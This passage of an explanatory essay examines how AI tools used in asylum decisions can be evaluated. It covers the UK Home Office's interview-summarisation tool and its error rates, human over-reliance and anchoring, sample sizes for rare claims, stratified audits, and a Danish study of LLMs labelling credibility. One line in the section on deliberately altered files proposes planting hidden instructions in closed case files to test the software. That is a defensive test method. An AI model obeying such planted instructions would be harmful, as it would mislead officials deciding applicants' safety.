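| "Not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" (Steyvers and colleagues) | Ordinary explanations | No better answers |
| A chart of reasons (Zhang and colleagues) | No reasons | None found |
| Recommendations with quoted passages (Worledge and colleagues) | No assistant | 5.3 points higher |

The three phrases in the third row work like bands of low, medium and high confidence. When the phrases matched the model's word probabilities, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the wrong ones.

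Another option is to show the two most likely answers, much as conformal prediction can. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items on which the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 items the model got right but did not rise significantly on the 76 it got wrong. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

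Giving people reasons along with the AI's advice has had mixed results. The income experiment showed the chart to only nine people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice made people slightly more confident in their own decisions, and adding explanations made no further difference. Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations may have increased reliance on wrong advice. There was more success in *From Text to Trust* (2025), where the system selected LLM-written analyses to suit each decision. These reduced people's reliance on wrong advice when they predicted incomes or reoffending.

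A reviewer can check a quoted passage, which gives it an advantage over general reasons or a summary. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut task time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Showing reviewers similar past cases can help them understand the software. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists who saw selected examples correctly predicted the AI's verdict in 6 of 8 trials on average. This result doesn't measure how well they diagnosed patients. Past asylum cases would also show the official how her colleagues had decided. A model trained on those decisions already reflects them, so she could again count the same evidence twice.

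An office can also have the official record her own view before she sees the score. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases researchers have found in judges. In a 2006 experiment it cites, German legal professionals who had rolled a high number on loaded dice proposed longer sentences for a shoplifter than those who rolled a low one.

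Deciding first can also anchor people, who tend to stick to their first assessment even when the AI is often more accurate. The income experiment cannot show which effect is larger, because everyone in it decided first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that make people think before accepting advice, including one in which they decide first. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less.

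In the printer's case, the official could write down whether she accepts the arrest, and why, before looking at the score. If she then changes her mind, she could record which document or passage persuaded her. If she can name only the score, she has found no new evidence about the printer.

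## Testing reliability on rare and contested cases

The British Home Office has tried an LLM with officials deciding real asylum claims, first in a pilot and then, from April 2026, across its whole asylum service. The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), summarises an interview transcript for the official. It gives no verdict or confidence score, but an official who starts from a summary that omits a fact may never look for that fact.

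### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the ACS tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each time a comparison group of 15 others worked without it. All came from two units that happened to be available. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

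Technical specialists checked every summary before an official used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way.

Officials who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups with the department's usual quality tool. They upheld a similar proportion in each group and attributed none of the failures to ACS, so the Home Office concluded that ACS had not affected decision quality.

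That conclusion applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. Because officials never received the 9% most likely to mislead them, the pilot could not show how often they would have noticed the errors.

The comparison was also too small to rule out an effect. The evaluation does not state how many decisions the reviewers checked. If they checked all 429 and found 54% satisfactory, the rate that Tuckett's inspectors calculated for routine checks, the difference between the two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 30 decisions from each group, the margin would be about 25 points, enough to hide a serious decline.

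Two sets of decisions can be similar in quality and both be poor. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors".

The evaluation relied on officials' own impressions to find out whether they depended too much on the summaries. In 11 interviews, nobody thought a summary had influenced a decision, but people can't report an influence they didn't notice. Only 26 of the 60 users in the first phase answered the survey. Of those 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

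The pilot offers almost no evidence about rare claims. Outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. It recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

### Checks after the rollout

ACS went live on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister responsible said in a written answer to Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence in a case (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). His department was still working out how to evaluate ACS in use.

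Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but the underlying counts come from the Home Office.

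Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports figures from the Home Office's response to a freedom of information request about quality checks after deployment. Specialists reviewed 203 summaries, passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unexplained. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or that reviewers had flagged, and 30 of them failed.

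The 45 failures are 22% of the sample, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 28%. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners also give a rate of 15%, which counts only the 30 failures at the second review. Its interval is about 11 to 20%, still above the pilot's 9%. If the second review included all 45 original failures, it must have reversed at least 15 of them. Specialists evidently found it hard to agree on what counted as a failure.

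The 0.3% is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. It assumes about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month over four months. The true share is probably higher, because ACS was in use for only a few days in April and may not have summarised every case. If the 203 summaries were selected at random, the exact share would barely affect their margin of error, which would be nearly the same for a total of 7,000 as for 70,000.

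Reviewers applied different standards in the pilot and the later checks, so the two error rates do not show that ACS got worse. In the pilot, reviewers could remove a summary for missing information. Illingworth reports that in the later checks, a summary failed if the reviewer found it no use for getting oriented in the case or gave it 2 or less for factual consistency. Reviewers also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there could not make it fail. The later standard was therefore more lenient about omissions, though it may have been stricter about usefulness, since a reviewer could fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful.

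The selection of cases may also have differed. The pilot covered every summary that two units received, but published accounts do not include how the Home Office chose the 203. If reviewers concentrated on long or difficult transcripts, the 22% failure rate would be higher than usual. Even so, neither rate is close to zero, and because so few summaries are checked, most of the flawed ones must now reach an official.

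Officials can report a bad summary by email, but Illingworth found that the inbox had received seven reports in four months. If ACS produced only 10,000 summaries and 15% were flawed, officials could have reported 1,500. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not bothered to report them.

The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them work through interview records and policy information. It says that it monitors performance regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The reply quoted there does not address the 45 failures.

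Reading the whole transcript would be a safeguard if officials had time for it. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of transcript review, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This is overstated, because officials can also read the transcript faster when a good summary has told them what to look for. But an official who checks every line of the summary against the transcript will save much less than 23 minutes.

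Outsiders have few ways to settle the question. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator decided that the Home Office could withhold requested material about the pilot's evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Open Rights Group found no plans for an independent audit. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that the tools will be included.

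### How many rare cases a test needs

Suppose an office checks ACS on 30 conversion claims like the hairdresser's and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean cases in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A classifier with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of making no errors on 30 test cases. With a 5% error rate, the chance is about 21%. Making no errors on 30 cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but weak evidence that it is below 5%.

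To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set the formula equal to 0.05. For small *p* the answer is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean cases leave an upper limit of about 10%, and an upper limit of 1% requires about 300. The table gives exact figures, and shows how quickly the requirement grows if the test finds any errors.

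| Errors found | Cases needed for a limit of 10% | Cases needed for a limit of 5% | Cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The office should choose the number of cases before it starts testing. If it can add cases whenever it finds an error and stop when the result looks good, the limits in the table no longer hold. It also has to choose its own limit, because even the EU AI Act sets no numerical standard for accuracy.

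These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Thirty conversion claims that went through the same interpreter are closer to one test of that interpreter's vocabulary than to 30 separate tests.

An office that receives 40 conversion claims a year would need seven and a half years to collect 300. By then it would probably have replaced the software, and the hairdresser's country might have changed its law. The office could pool cases with offices in other countries, or publish the weaker limit that its 40 cases support. If that limit is too high for a decision about someone's safety, officials can handle these claims without the software.

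### Sampling by stratum

A random sample of all files contains few rare claims. If conversion claims make up 1% of files, a sample of 203 will include about two on average and has a 13% chance of including none. All 203 summaries could pass without providing useful evidence about converts.

Testers can divide the files into strata, or groups defined in advance, and take a random sample from each. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 files a year and checks 600 summaries.

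| Stratum | Files per year | Checked | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common claims, common languages | 9,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 3–8% |
| Common claims, rare languages | 800 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11–21% |
| Conversion claims | 200 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 18–34% |

The sample contains 70 errors in 600 summaries, but the office's overall error rate is not 11.7%, because the testers deliberately checked more of the rare files. To correct for this, they weight each stratum's rate by its share of all files:

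0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 15% + 0.02 × 25% = 6.2%

An office that published only the average error rate of 6.2% would hide that one in four summaries is wrong for converts. It should report the worst group's error rate alongside the average, with the uncertainty interval and the number of cases. For a classifier, it should also report false alarms and misses separately for each group.

When testers compare many groups, the worst one can look bad by chance. If 20 groups each have a true error rate of 10% and testers check 30 files in each, there is a 78% chance that at least one group will have an observed error rate of 20% or more. Testers should check the worst group again with new files before concluding that the software makes more errors on that group.

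Test results can be broken down by obvious characteristics such as language, nationality and type of claim, and transcript length is easy to add. The Home Office did not publish a breakdown of its 9% or 22% figures by any of these characteristics. Even such a breakdown cannot reveal problems in subgroups that nobody thought to record.

A second Home Office tool, Asylum Policy Search, has a similar gap. It finds and summarises country information. Open Rights Group argues in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that the tool's narrow range of sources may disadvantage people whose cases fall outside common patterns. In its pilot, the Home Office found similar outcomes with and without the tool across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it logged only 484 cases across both groups, too few to test many rare kinds of claim. According to the Electronic Immigration Network,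 a minister confirmed that testing of the tool had ended by August 2026.

### Danish decisions labelled by experts

Testers also need to know how often experts agree with one another on contested cases. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) measured this before they tested any models. Their dataset, RAB-Cred, contains 273 written decisions by the Danish Refugee Appeals Board, whose decisions Katsikouli and colleagues also studied. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used 73 to develop the method and kept 200 for the test.

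The experts and the models labelled each decision "positive" if the board believed the applicant, "negative" if it did not, and "absent" if it had not assessed the applicant's credibility. The board does not always state its assessment explicitly. In one case, the board gave protection to a Somali girl who had lived in Yemen since she was five. It did not call her account credible, but it accepted the facts on which her claim rested, so the experts chose "positive".

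The outcome of a case is a poor substitute for such a label. Across the full dataset, the board believed the applicant in 27 of the 199 cases where it upheld a refusal. On the test cases, a simple rule that inferred the label from the outcome had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the three labels) of only 53%.

Two experts in refugee law agreed on detailed definitions while working through the first 73 cases, then labelled the 200 test cases separately. They disagreed on four. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.97. It is calculated as

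κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement, here 98%, and p_e is the agreement expected if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random, here about 37%. A third expert decided the four disputed cases. In three of these, both of the first two experts had been highly confident, so their confidence would not have identified the dispute.

The researchers tried 21 open-weight models, which an office can download and run on its own computers, with 30 prompts each. They selected five models, with three prompts each, based on the results on the development cases. These 15 model-prompt pairs had macro-F1 scores between 84.4% and 94.7% on the test cases.

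All 15 pairs of model and prompt were right on 144 of the 200 decisions, or 72%. For the other 56, whether the answer was right depended on which pair the office used. Changing the prompt generally affected individual answers more than changing the model did. Qwen3-30B's average score was stable across prompts, but the cases it got right varied more than any other model's. An office that looked only at that average would not notice that a new prompt had moved the errors from some people's files to others'.

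Taking the most common label among the 15 pairs gave 192 correct answers, compared with 189 for the best single pair. More than half of the eight errors in these combined labels confused a positive assessment with a negative one. One of the original experts reviewed all eight and judged four acceptable, two understandable and two unacceptable. Each of the 15 pairs made at least one unacceptable mistake when used alone.

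These judgements are uncertain because they came from a single expert who had helped create the labels. In the two cases that nearly all the pairs got wrong, the expert found the models' answer acceptable and doubted the original label. Those labels may be wrong, or the models' answers may have influenced the expert.

Disagreement among the models was a useful warning. Whenever fewer than three-quarters of the pairs were right, at least one expert had reported medium or low confidence. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest having an expert review the cases on which the models disagree. In this test, the expert would have reviewed about 55 decisions, and the other 145 would have contained at most one error. One error in 145 is still compatible with an underlying error rate of just over 3%.

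Labelling a written decision is much easier than judging a claim, because the board had already heard the applicant and written down its reasons. The models only had to work out what the board thought. They could have labelled all 200 decisions correctly without being able to tell whether any applicant was truthful. The researchers also note that their sample does not represent the more than 10,000 published decisions, and that they tested no model with more than 35 billion parameters. Larger models may do better, but a model that misreads the conclusion of a short decision is unlikely to be more reliable on a 41-page transcript with no conclusion.

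### Cases with independent proof

A test of credibility judgements needs some cases in which the truth became known by other means. For example, a printer's claim that he was arrested might be confirmed if his government fell and researchers found a ledger in the police archives that listed him as a prisoner from 14 to 23 March. Testers could give the software his file as it was on the day of the decision, without the ledger, and check whether it rated the claim as doubtful.

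Even a few dozen such cases would help show how often the software rejects true accounts, which thousands of past decisions cannot do. They would be less useful for measuring how often it accepts false ones. The police may have held some people without recording it, so a name missing from the ledger does not prove that an account is false.

As with selective labels, cases whose truth becomes known are not typical. For example, a police station that keeps careful records may also issue release papers, which would make its former prisoners' claims easier to judge. In experiments such as the Finnish one with Turkish participants, researchers know which accounts are true and which are invented, but the participants do not face deportation.

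### Deliberately altered files

Testers of document checkers can create cases with known answers by mixing their own forgeries with genuine documents. They should make the forgeries with editing tools that are not represented in the checker's training data, because detectors often do worse on unfamiliar types of forgery. They should also photograph the documents with ordinary phones and send them through messaging apps, as applicants do.

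The genuine documents in a test set need to be chosen as carefully as the forgeries. If they are all clean specimens, the test won't reveal the false alarms that worn stamps and misspelt names can cause. The test also needs enough forgeries to estimate the miss rate precisely. A checker that caught 27 of 30 would have an observed miss rate of 10%, but the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 26%.

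Planted forgeries cannot show how many forgeries the office receives, or whether real forgers use the same methods. They also do not test for certificates that a bribed clerk issued on the correct paper. Testers can plant hidden instructions in the same way. They should use copies of closed files for both tests, because in a live case an official might hold a planted forgery against a real applicant.

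Another test gives the classifier two copies of a file that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as the order of the documents or the phone used to photograph them. Testers do not need to know whether the account in the file is true, because the right answer is the same for both copies.

Suppose the software flags only one of the two copies in 24 of 300 pairs. A change that should not matter then alters the result for 8% of applicants. If the software flagged the altered copy in 18 of those 24 pairs and the original in 6, the change probably also pushes scores in one direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

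Truly irrelevant details can be hard to find. Changing the printer's surname, for example, might suggest a different religion or region, which could change his risk. The test also measures only stability, so a program that rejected every applicant would pass.

### Later cases, appeals and divided experts

Testers should include cases from after the training period, as Ovcharov did with Ukrainian wartime rulings. This is harder with an LLM, because its training text may describe events that happened after officials decided the test cases. The training text of a model trained in 2026 probably covers the fall of Kabul, so its results on Afghan claims from September 2021 would not show how a sudden change affects its accuracy. Testing that requires cases later than the model's training data. Even then, the test measures the loss of accuracy from a past change, and the next change may cause a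 larger loss.

Appeals provide many contested cases. ECRE reports that British judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them, although most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer. Testers could select appeals that succeeded without new evidence and give the software each file as the first official had it. They could then count how often it identified the problem that the judge later found.

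The test also needs failed appeals, because otherwise a program that objected to every refusal would get a perfect score. It should include refusals that the Home Office withdrew before a judge ruled, since some of these may have been the clearest mistakes. Appeals rarely reveal applications that were wrongly granted, however, and judges may also be mistaken.

For other contested cases, testers can ask several experts to assess each file independently and record every answer. Suppose three of five experts accept the printer's account of his arrest. If the testers kept only the majority answer, a model that put the probability of acceptance at 60% and one that put it at 95% would both count as correct. If they instead compare each probability with all five votes, the average squared error is 0.24 for the first model and 0.36 for the second. The first model does better because its probability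 matches the split among the experts.

Five experts from the same office may share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. A better panel would include people with different experience, some of whom have represented applicants. Discarding the files they disagree on would produce cleaner labels but remove the contested cases from the test.

### Officials and software together

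An office also needs to test the decisions that officials make with the software. It can assign files at random to officials who have the tool and officials who do not, then compare their decisions with the known truth or a panel's assessment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of correct decisions from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 files in each group. The comparison group in the ACS pilot logged 95 files. The number needed is higher still because decisions by the same official tend to resemble one another.

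Testers can learn more from fewer files by including known errors. The Home Office could give officials the summaries that its specialists removed from the pilot, along with the full transcripts, and count how many notice the problems.

A trial of this kind measures how people behave when they know someone is studying them. It may not predict their behavior after a year of routine use, when they may reject the software's advice less often, as the radiologists did.

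Comparing an office's results before and after a rollout is cheaper but much less informative. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that average monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staff losses, new policies or harder cases could explain these changes, rather than the AI tools.

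### Random audits in use

Once the software is in use, only regular checks of live files can show how well it handles current claims. Auditors should choose files at random within each stratum, including files that nobody has complained about. They should read the transcript and list the important facts before they open the summary, because omissions are hard to notice in fluent text.

Such an audit is feasible. Officials in the pilot took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary. At that speed, checking 300 summaries would take 360 hours, and checking 300 in each of six strata would take 2,160. If ACS saves 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases, it saves nearly 27,000 hours in four months, and the larger audit would use about 8% of that time. The proportion would be higher if ACS handled fewer cases or saved less time than the pilot suggested.

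Auditors who compare a summary with its transcript cannot detect an interpreter's mistake that appears in both. They would need the recording to find it, and they would need independent evidence to determine whether the applicant told the truth.

The result also depends on what auditors count as an error. Under the Home Office's current rule, a summary of the printer's interview would not fail just because it left out the interpreter's correction.
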